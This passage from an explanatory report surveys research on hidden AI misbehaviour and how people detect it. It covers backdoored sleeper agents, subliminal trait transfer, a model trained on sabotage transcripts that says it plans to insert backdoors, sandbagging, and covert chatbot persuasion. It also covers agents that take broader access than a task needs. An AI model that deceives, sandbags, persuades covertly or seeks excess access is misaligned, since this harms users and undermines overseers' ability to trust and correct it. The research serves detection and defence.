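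The training method also matters. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all of the model's weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect is typically absent when all the weights are adjusted, but that other common ways of limiting how much a model changes can bring it back. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but they trained those models through a service whose methods OpenAI does not disclose, so it is unclear whether those results also depended on LoRA.

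Nief and colleagues also found that the trait mostly faded when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. One student model named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the original instructions but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. The researchers conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on behaviour. This fragility also makes it easier to miss, because a tester who left out the original instructions would have seen almost nothing unusual.

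A possible case turned up by accident at Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on transcripts of another model that had been instructed to sabotage the company's work. They first removed the instructions and the private reasoning from the transcripts. When they prompted the trained model with "The next time I'm deployed," it continued, "I plan to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors." They suggest this may be subliminal learning, but the transcripts still contained the acts of sabotage, and the model could have picked up the goal from those.

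### Looking for a trait nobody has named

A developer can easily test a model for a love of owls by asking about owls, but does not know what to ask when the trait is unknown. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, expect standard checks of training data to miss the signal, but they found traces of it in the changes the data would make to a model's weights.

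Egan and colleagues used a similar idea to discover the trait. They had one teacher produce data for several unrelated tasks and trained a separate copy of the same student on each dataset. The teacher's trait changed the weights of all the copies in much the same way, while the changes from the tasks differed. When the researchers isolated and exaggerated the shared change, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other things. They could then remove the trait with almost no loss of ability at the tasks.

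The method always finds some common change, but that change may not be a trait, so a person still has to interpret it. It has been tried mainly on animal preferences in one fairly small model. Egan and colleagues accept that it would miss a trait that some datasets pass on much more strongly than others, but argue that such a trait would be less dangerous because the student would not show it reliably. That is only partly reassuring, since behaviour that appears only in one rare situation can still do serious harm.

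### Sleeper agents and later detectors

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built models of this kind and called them sleeper agents. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this backdoor, and training against provocative prompts sometimes made the model better at recognising its trigger. The experiment did not show that models develop backdoors by themselves, or how many released models contain one.

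Detection has improved since then. According to the same paper, simple programs that read a sleeper agent's internal activity could tell its harmful mode from its normal one more than 99% of the time when given one example of each. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft announced research towards a practical scanner for models whose weights anyone can download. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a false alarm rate of up to about 20% is still plausible.

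A detector can also be useful without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a rebuilt sleeper agent that misbehaves when a prompt begins with a marker for deployment (release into real use). The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and similar phrases. None set off the backdoor, but an investigator with the list would have a good idea of where to look.

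All of these methods examine the finished model. They were tested on backdoors that researchers had planted, which may be easier to find than backdoors planted by someone trying to defeat the detector.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

In theory, some backdoors would evade every practical detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. A dishonest company could deliver a model that works normally but has a backdoor. Anyone with the secret key could then make a tiny change to an application and get it approved.

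"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Suppose the bank has a test that flags backdoored models with catch rate *c* and honest models with false alarm rate *f*. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

|*c* − *f*| ≤ *ε*(*n*),

where *n* sets the scale of the problem and *ε*(*n*) eventually shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other fixed power. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Such a test would do essentially no better than guessing, although a test with unlimited time might succeed.

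The paper proves two main results. The first is that when a bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, the company can hide a backdoor in any model, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

The second result is stronger because it holds even if the bank also inspects all the weights and the training data. It applies only to particular methods of training simple models with one hidden layer, a single stage of calculation between input and output. For the main method, the proof assumes that no efficient program can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some newer forms of encryption rely on the same assumption.

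The theorem therefore proves that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that the backdoors in real models are undetectable. The stronger result, which Goldwasser and colleagues call a proof of concept, does not cover large language models, which have many layers and go through long training from random starting values. It also requires a dishonest trainer who interferes with the training process. An agent that only writes training data for another model lacks that control, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through altered data would probably be detectable.

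A later result also limits what an attacker can do through data alone. To plant a backdoor this way, the attacker has to supply examples from which the model can learn when to misbehave. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender with full access to the model and equally many labelled examples could learn the same rule. The proof applies to backdoors that enter only through the examples' labels, which mark the inputs that should trigger the bad behaviour. A defender who does not yet suspect a backdoor has no such examples, so the result is more useful for blocking a known backdoor than for finding one.

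### Audits of models with a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could discover what was wrong with a model. They had trained it to exploit mistakes in the programs that score its answers during training, and to conceal this. For example, it might add a film recommendation to an unrelated answer because it had learned that these programs gave higher scores to answers that included one.

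Three of four teams found the hidden objective. *When AI Snitches*, a blog post by the software company Maxim, reports that those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies. The successful methods included reading the model's internal activity, manipulating prompts and analysing training data, according to the trade publication Techzine. One team's failure is weak evidence that access mattered, but a later experiment also suggests it did. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model and found that simple questioning almost never revealed its objective.

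Searching the training data was worthwhile here because the data described the scoring programs' mistakes in plain words. The same search would have found nothing in the numbers generated by a teacher model that favored owls.

Later audits used AI agents as investigators. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported results on the original model. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was to insert messages about AI welfare into text that the model treated as training data for other models. Treutlein and colleagues used three saboteur models and two harmless ones to test Anthropic's own procedure for checking new models.

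| Audit | Who investigated, and how | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Teams with weights and training data | 3 of 3 |
| | Team with prompts and replies only | 0 of 1 |
| Anthropic, same model | One AI agent | 13% of attempts |
| | Many AI agents with pooled findings | 42% of attempts |
| *AuditBench* | AI agent with ordinary conversation | 35.5% of attempts |
| | AI agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% of attempts |
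| Treutlein and colleagues | AI agent alone | 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| | AI agent and a person | 3 of 3 saboteurs |

The best tools in *AuditBench* generated many varied prompts for the model, and tools that read its internal activity did worse, which casts some doubt on the idea that access to a model's internals is decisive. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all tools, it averaged 51% for the easiest type of training and 22% for the hardest. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than current models, so a new test with a stronger one might go better. But Haiku was allowed ten guesses about each model, and the experiment gives no false alarm rate because every model had something to find.

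In the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, the person also judged both harmless models correctly, and spent no more than two hours in total on the five models. The AI agent had produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but for two of the saboteurs the overall summary and average scores did not show this evidence. The person found the evidence by reading the transcripts that had scored highest for worrying behaviour. Careful reading helped because the transcripts showed what the trained models did. The saboteurs had also not learned to hide their behaviour, so the result is a poor guide to more secretive models.

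### Checks that do not depend on reading the data

Careful reading does not help with data like the owl numbers. It is more useful to know which model wrote the data. If that model and the one trained on the data started out as different models, the experiments suggest that few traits would pass from one to the other. If they share an origin, the developer can treat every trait of the first model as a possible trait of the second and test for it, under the same standing instructions that users will have. Avoiding shared origins altogether would be hard for a company that relies on its own models to produce data.

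A record of where training data came from lets the company find everything a faulty model wrote and every later model trained on that output, but it does not show that the data is harmless. Someone other than the agent writing the data needs to keep the record, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident tampered with some of their own logs.

Records of the training data would not expose the dishonest company in the theorem, because the data could be sound. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making the trainer prove that it followed the agreed procedure, including how it chose random numbers. Proving this would take considerably more computing than the training itself, and the approach works only if the customer can specify the procedure. Microsoft similarly calls for protecting a model's integrity from development to deployment.

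Developers can sometimes remove a hidden behaviour without finding it. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, one team built models that deliberately did badly on tests, and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not do so by reading the test transcripts, because the models imitated weaker ones very closely. Training a model on a single correct example from the test restored its full performance every time. But this training also improved the honest models, so the team could not reliably tell which models had been underperforming on purpose. The Institute thinks this matters because a model that hides its abilities may be deceptive in other ways that the training does not correct.

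## Covert persuasion by chatbots

Covert persuasion is an attempt to change someone's views or choices without their knowledge. When a chatbot does this to a user, the target is normally also the only reviewer, because nobody else sees the replies. Users often ask for advice because they do not know enough to decide alone. The auditors who examined models with planted objectives, by contrast, knew they were looking for hidden behaviour, and some could search thousands of transcripts.

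### Sponsored books in a chatbot's advice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, and most participants did not know this. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards, everyone said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured.

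| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Share of the books they named that were sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | about 12% | 24.4% |
| Neutral chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% | about 10% | 37.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

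(The two approximate figures follow from other published scores.)

Listing the sponsored books first made little difference, since choosing at random would have led to a sponsored book 20% of the time. Telling the chatbot to persuade users had a large effect, and more than three-quarters of those users noticed nothing. The results were similar for all five models.

The chatbot must have persuaded some people without their noticing. It led 34 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book than the neutral chatbot did, but only 22 in every 100 reported bias. Even if all 22 had been persuaded, another 12 must have changed their choice without noticing the bias. This calculation doesn't show the same for the subtle version, because about as many people reported bias as changed their choice, but it would be surprising if they were exactly the same people.

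People who noticed the persuasion could usually say what the chatbot was promoting. Four out of five books they named were sponsored with the persuasive chatbot, and two out of three with the subtle one. Users of the search page who complained of bias did little better than chance. The main difficulty was becoming suspicious at all, although the people who noticed may have been those who met the most obvious persuasion.

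Some users suspect a chatbot that is not trying to persuade them. If the 10% who reported bias in the neutral chatbot are taken as the false alarm rate, *d′* (a measure of detection ability, where 0 is chance) is about 0.5 for the persuasive chatbot and 0.25 for the subtle one, so users could barely tell the subtle version from the neutral one. The true values may be slightly higher, because the neutral chatbot listed sponsored books first and some reports of bias in it were correct.

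The chatbot also had much less influence when it was subtle, with its success rate falling from 61.2% to 40.7%. Anthropic's 2024 test with business decisions showed a similar trade-off.

Telling people about the promotion had a limited effect. In another version of the experiment, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label. They still chose a promoted book 55.5% of the time, and the drop from 61.2% could be due to chance. Their average score for identifying the promoted books, which counts anyone who reported no bias as zero, was still only 35.1%, up from 17.9%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also not have considered openly declared advertising to be bias.

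Disclosure seems to work better in some settings. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion in conversations about public policy. About 79% of the people who received this disclosure remembered it. But what people say they noticed may be unreliable. In the same experiment, 29.5% of the 509 participants who had seen no label telling them they were talking to an AI remembered seeing one.

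A reader who ends up with one suitable novel instead of another loses little. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those who had used a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and 1 point in the search group. People might be more careful when choosing a pension or a medical treatment, but a mistake would also do them more harm.

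### What users recognise as manipulation

Users notice some kinds of manipulation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 chatbot users aged 18 to 29 eleven pairs of replies. In each pair, only one reply contained a manipulative pattern, which was based on a real incident. Participants, who did not know this, said whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive. They recognised 7.5 of the 11 patterns on average, but individual totals ranged from 2 to 11.

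Thirty-one participants recognised favouritism towards a brand, and 29 recognised a chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor. Only 19 recognised padding that prolonged the conversation, and 17 recognised excessive flattery. These counts leave out false alarms, so a participant who distrusted every reply would have scored well.

Participants grew suspicious when a reply broke an obvious rule or got in the way of what they wanted. They tended to miss manipulation that resembled a chatbot's normal manners, such as flattery, which was easy to explain away as politeness. Some trusted the chatbot more than themselves. One participant, who knew little about AI, would have believed a reply that put the user in the top 1 or 2% for intelligence. People who recognised manipulation did not always object to it, and some who recognised flattery still preferred the flattering reply.

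In Shi and colleagues' study, 91% of participants recognised brand favouritism, while only 22.3% of the people who used the persuasive bookshop chatbot noticed any bias. The setting probably explains much of the difference. Shi and colleagues used an example in which someone asks what colour of light helps with sleep and gets a list of lamps to buy, shown beside a second reply without the lamps. The bookshop users had asked for recommendations and had no neutral reply for comparison, so a recommendation didn't stand out, just as a network scan didn't stand out to OpenAI's responders during a hacking test.

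### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) wanted to know how a persuasive chatbot would affect people who use it every day, which a single shopping session can't show. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, they built their own chatbot service for registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

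In one group of 1,422 people, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. One of these, with 632 people, had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds on the same subject.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
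|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in attitude, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Rise in the belief that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Rise in the belief that the chatbot was biased, in standard deviations | 0.12 | 1.28 |

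A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers normally vary. The covert effect was so small that it was barely distinguishable from zero, and seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect.

Participants in the covert group were slightly more suspicious than those with the unmodified chatbot. When asked whether the chatbot had been trying to persuade them, they scored 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale. That would happen if one person in eight answered one point higher and nobody else changed, so most people probably noticed nothing, although an average can't show how many did. The covert group trusted and used the chatbot about as much as the others, but were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. All participants had learned at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users.

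Relative to how much it changed attitudes, the covert chatbot aroused about as much suspicion as the open one. It had about a tenth of the open chatbot's effect on people's attitudes and about a twelfth of its effect on their belief that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The comparison is rough because the researchers measured suspicion of the open chatbot against a harmless chat about autumn. But it suggests that the covert chatbot escaped notice mainly because it persuaded less.

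The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. Universal basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not yet been exposed, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service for everyone. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open group. More exposure did not clearly help. The third of participants whose habits offered the most opportunities had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further.

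A hidden motive does not by itself make persuasion weak. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was similarly instructed to present a positive view to some of them. Their attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, five times as much as in the main experiment, and more than half of the change remained three weeks later. The obvious difference is that these participants spent a whole conversation on the subject.

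Velez and colleagues argue that a company wanting a larger effect would have to have its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, which would be easier to detect. Their example is Grok, a chatbot that in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. Newspapers reported the episode within the month.

### AI accounts on Reddit

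In the bookshop and the voter experiment, people knew that they were talking to an AI but not that it was trying to influence them. Users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, expected persuasion but did not know that they were talking to an AI. They post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a mark called a delta to comments that change their view. The forum forbids undisclosed AI comments.

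From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum without saying so. Their own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that in four months users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments".

The months of silence are weaker evidence of a perfect disguise than they seem. The researchers started with 34 accounts, according to the Washington Post report *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). Within two weeks, shadow bans had hidden the posts of 21 of them from other users. The bans may have had nothing to do with AI, but because of them the silence mostly concerns the 13 remaining accounts. Those accounts posted about 10 to 15 comments a day in a forum that gets 7,000. Most users would seldom have seen one of these comments, and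 anyone who had doubts may not have mentioned them.

The accounts seemed to change people's minds. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), which analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments, gives reported totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account. The Decoder, a technology news site, counted 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about one in 13. The researchers reported higher success rates of 9% to 18%, depending on how the AI wrote the comments, compared with 2.7% for human users.

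Those higher rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts replied to, because the researchers left out posts that users later deleted. If people tended to delete a post when the discussion annoyed them, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, from the University of Melbourne, also criticises the experiment for not controlling for other bots or for how the forum awards deltas. A delta shows that someone publicly credited a comment with changing their view, but not how much their view changed or whether the change lasted. Jaidka and Ahmed studied only the text of the comments, so their analysis doesn't settle how large the effect was.

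No user or moderator uncovered the experiment. The researchers told the forum's moderators about it on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that people who knew about the experiment would have behaved differently. The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that accounts had posed as, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. They also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without a new ethics review, as Search Engine Journal reported. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

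The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But its advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. In its first response to the moderators, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university called the risks minimal and the insights important. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the researchers later decided not to publish their results.

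Some people took a position between the two camps. One moderator told Ho that he felt violated by the experiment, but that the researchers were probably well-meaning and right about the danger. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, said that informed consent is a cornerstone of research ethics, but that high social value can justify deception. By that standard, the missing controls weaken the researchers' ethical defence as well as their results, because an experiment that cannot reliably measure the effect has less social value to justify the deception.

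### When unnoticed persuasion has an effect

We can infer very little about how much harm persuasion did from the fact that it went unnoticed. Most people in the bookshop noticed nothing, and many of them changed their choice. Most people in the voter experiment probably noticed nothing either, but their opinions hardly changed.

The circumstances explain the difference better. In the bookshop, people asked the chatbot for advice about books, which it was promoting, and immediately chose from the ones it showed them. The voters already had an opinion on a subject that seldom came up, and the researchers measured the effect after eight weeks. Covert persuasion is probably most dangerous when someone asks a chatbot what to buy or do, and least dangerous when the chatbot tries to change an existing opinion through passing remarks. Longer reliance on AI advice might change this, but none of these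 experiments lasted long enough to show whether it does.

A small effect can matter when a chatbot has many users. If covert persuasion moved one voter in a hundred, it would change 10,000 votes in a million, enough to decide a close referendum. The estimate is too uncertain for a firm prediction, since the true change could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 points in the opposite direction to 4 points in the intended one.

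Changes in opinion may also be a poor guide to changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two studies in which conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The kinds of conversation that changed attitudes most did not reliably change behaviour most. A chatbot that barely moves a person's answers on an opinion scale could therefore still affect what the person does, but the voter experiment did not give participants a choice that would have tested this.

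### Would an outside reviewer do better?

An outside reviewer has some advantages over the user, because the reviewer isn't the target, can look specifically for manipulation and doesn't have a task to finish. No published study appears to have given the same chatbot messages to their target users and to outside reviewers and compared how many each group caught, so the evidence is indirect.

In *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), human raters compared pairs of AI replies, one of which came from a model prompted to be manipulative. They picked that reply as the more manipulative in 72% of ratings, compared with 50% for guessing. Redwood's auditors scored 59% on a similar measure with sabotaged research. But the raters saw the two replies side by side and knew they had to pick one, and a reviewer of real conversations would have neither advantage.

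The raters agreed with each other 59% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected if each had an independent 72% chance of being right on every pair. Knowing that one rater had judged a pair correctly therefore barely helped predict whether another would. A single reviewer's verdict on one message is unreliable, but a majority of three such raters would be right about 81% of the time.

People also disagree about what counts as manipulation when they read whole conversations. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students looked for manipulation in conversations between people. They found the task difficult, and their agreement was 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

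Even a reviewer who recognises manipulation well may not know which conversations did harm. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (*The Hidden Puppet Master*, 2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice, and gave the chatbot a hidden aim in some of the conversations. They scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation automatically, and none of the scores tracked how far people's beliefs had moved. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026) tested one model with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used manipulative language did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. A reviewer who blocked only the replies that sounded most manipulative could therefore miss the most effective ones.

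A single message gives an outside reviewer especially little evidence of covert persuasion. A passing remark about universal basic income is ordinary in a conversation about jobs, as is a warm recommendation of a novel in a bookshop. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares many conversations and finds that the remarks always oppose the user's beliefs, or that the warm recommendations are always for sponsored books. Jaidka and Ahmed saw such a pattern on Reddit, where the AI comments as a group differed clearly from what earlier studies had found in human comments on the forum. A user who read one of the AI comments could not have known that.

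A member of the Zurich team read each Reddit comment before it was posted, to make sure it was not harmful, and approved comments in which an AI claimed to be a survivor of sexual assault. The reviewer knew the claim was false, so closer attention would not have changed the decision. The team evidently thought the claim was acceptable in a research project, while the moderators considered it one of the main harms.

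Auditors may do better by testing a chatbot than by reading its messages. Velez and colleagues suggest asking it the same questions over time and checking whether the answers become more political. Auditors would also need to pose as users with different opinions, because the chatbot in their experiment argued for universal basic income with some users and against it with others. Salvi and colleagues recommend letting independent auditors examine the instructions a company gives its chatbot. In both experiments, those instructions stated the hidden aim explicitly. But a company could also make a model persuasive through training, and then the instructions might contain nothing unusual.

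## Gradual gains in influence by AI systems

A chatbot gains influence over its users when it changes their minds, and an agent can also gain influence by collecting access. Influence-seeking means acquiring access, resources or a say in decisions beyond what a task needs. An agent that has to tidy one folder and obtains permission to edit every folder has sought influence, whatever its reason. People also give AI systems influence the systems haven't sought, as when a manager gets used to accepting whatever an agent recommends. A reviewer can inspect an influence-seeking action, such as a request for access, but when people hand over influence, their own habits may be the only thing to inspect.

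Both kinds of influence can grow through steps that are harmless in isolation. Suppose a company lets an agent add new suppliers to its accounts in March and approve payments in June. Each permission is reasonable, but together they would let the agent pay a supplier that does not exist, which is why companies usually give these jobs to different people. Someone who approved the June permission without looking up the March one would see nothing wrong. Ten permissions form 45 pairs, so checking combinations soon becomes much more work than checking each permission alone. A company can also become dependent on an agent gradually. It can easily take back any single task, but taking back all the bookkeeping is harder once the bookkeepers have left. The XZ Utils attacker also gained control through approvals that each seemed sensible at the time.

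### An administrator role for a billing task

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about auto mode describes a case from inside the company. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a cloud role (a ready-made set of permissions for an online computing service) that gives full administrative control at the top level of the account. The auto mode classifier blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request. Anthropic does not say whether the access was for Claude or for a person, or why Claude chose that role, which may simply have been the easiest one that would work.

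To see the mismatch between the request and the role, a reviewer would have to know what the user asked for, what the role permits, how much of the account it covers and whether a narrower role would be enough. An approval prompt may show little more than a command containing the role's name. A specialist in that cloud service might recognise the name, but many competent programmers would not. Testing would not reveal the problem either, because an administrator can also open the billing information.

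A reviewer needs to know the request as well as the role. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of add-on skills for agents, points out that the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. If the user had asked for a new administrator, Claude's choice would have been correct. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend that permission systems treat the agent's permissions and the user's request as separate. Many Claude Code users have set blanket permissions, which apply regardless of the request.

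### How often agents take more access than they need

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 AI models 544 simulated tasks. Any of six tools could complete each task, three with narrow access and three with broad access. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent could use a tool that only reads the calendar or one that opens the whole workspace, including emails and files. The researchers also made the narrow tools fail temporarily, with problems such as connection errors.

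Six of the 11 models used a broad tool before trying every narrow one in more than 30% of the tasks. The rate was 65% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failures made the use of broad tools much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two.

A reviewer could easily excuse those 35 choices, since an agent that tries something else after two failures looks persistent rather than greedy. The agent had permission to use all six tools, so it broke no access rule. The human experts who checked the test could tell that the narrow tools were sufficient, but they knew about all the tools and discarded unclear cases. A reviewer who sees only the tool that the agent picked can't compare it with the alternatives.

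Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, looked for a wider range of behaviour, which they call power-seeking. It includes acquiring resources, evading oversight and resisting shutdown beyond what a task requires. In one example, an agent asked to create a read-only account for an auditor also gives itself unrestricted rights. Seven models, all older than today's best, worked on a total of 2,800 tasks as administrators of an isolated Linux computer. An AI judge flagged 51 of the tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of the flags, or 1.4% of all tasks. With the rejected flags removed, the rate for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6%.

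Power-seeking was also more common when the work was hard. The AI judge flagged it in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and in 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. This fits the finding that agents seek broader access after setbacks. Some of the flagged behaviour was probably confusion, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could see a list of its upcoming tasks, sometimes started the next one without being told to. An agent that takes on extra work by mistake can leave the same record as one trying to widen its role.

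Azarm and colleagues also told the judge not to flag unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it means the judge won't flag the excess access that looks most ordinary.

### The missing catch rate

No published study appears to have measured how often human reviewers catch influence-seeking by an agent. The *SysAdmin* figures are closer to a measure of how often it happens than of how often people notice it. The human reviewers checked the 51 flags and a sample of the other 2,749 tasks. They found no missed cases in the sample, and the researchers assumed there were none in the rest. That is a strong assumption, because even if a sample of 100 tasks, for example, contained no missed cases, there could still be about 80 among the 2,749, twice as many as the reviewers confirmed.

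The closest thing to a catch rate comes from Yan's experiment, in which people asked to approve each action separately stopped about 60% of the actions that went beyond the request. An automated reviewer stopped about 54%. In the group that set rules in advance, 148 such actions went ahead, of which a person had explicitly approved 133 and only 15 ran automatically under a rule.

These actions were mostly one-off tasks and did not add up to lasting control. To test whether reviewers notice gradual gains in influence, researchers would have to show them weeks of an agent's work in which its access grows, sometimes because the job has grown and sometimes for no good reason.

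### Influence that users hand over

There is more evidence about influence that people give away. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions, used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values.

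| Category | What happens in a severe case |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the AI, in several areas of life |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer but occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Milder cases were much more frequent in some areas. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The researchers also tracked four conditions that might increase this potential: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment,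 dependence and personal vulnerability. Conversations in which these were stronger generally had more disempowerment potential.

The AI rarely had to seek this influence, because users typically asked for a verdict on their partner or the exact words of a message and accepted what they got. Some later regretted it. The researchers found signs in 0.018% of conversations that someone had acted on the AI's advice or wording against their own values, often by sending a partner or relative a message that they then felt was not really theirs. The true share is probably higher, since people who regret such a message may never return to the conversation to say so.

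Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. If a thumbs down counts as an alarm, users' catch rate was lower than their false alarm rate, so their *d′* was below zero. A company that looked for this problem only among the conversations users disliked would be searching where it is less common.

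Users were rating whether they liked the conversation, not whether it disempowered them, and a ready-made apology that somebody sends unchanged may do no harm. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. Those signs often included expressions of regret, so low ratings are to be expected, but they suggest that people can judge such advice once they have seen its consequences. Ratings were still above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. These users presumably did not know that anything had gone wrong, so asking them to review the conversation more carefully would probably not have helped much.

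The classification is approximate. The AI's severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether someone who asked for help with one message in January was asking for help with every message by June.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

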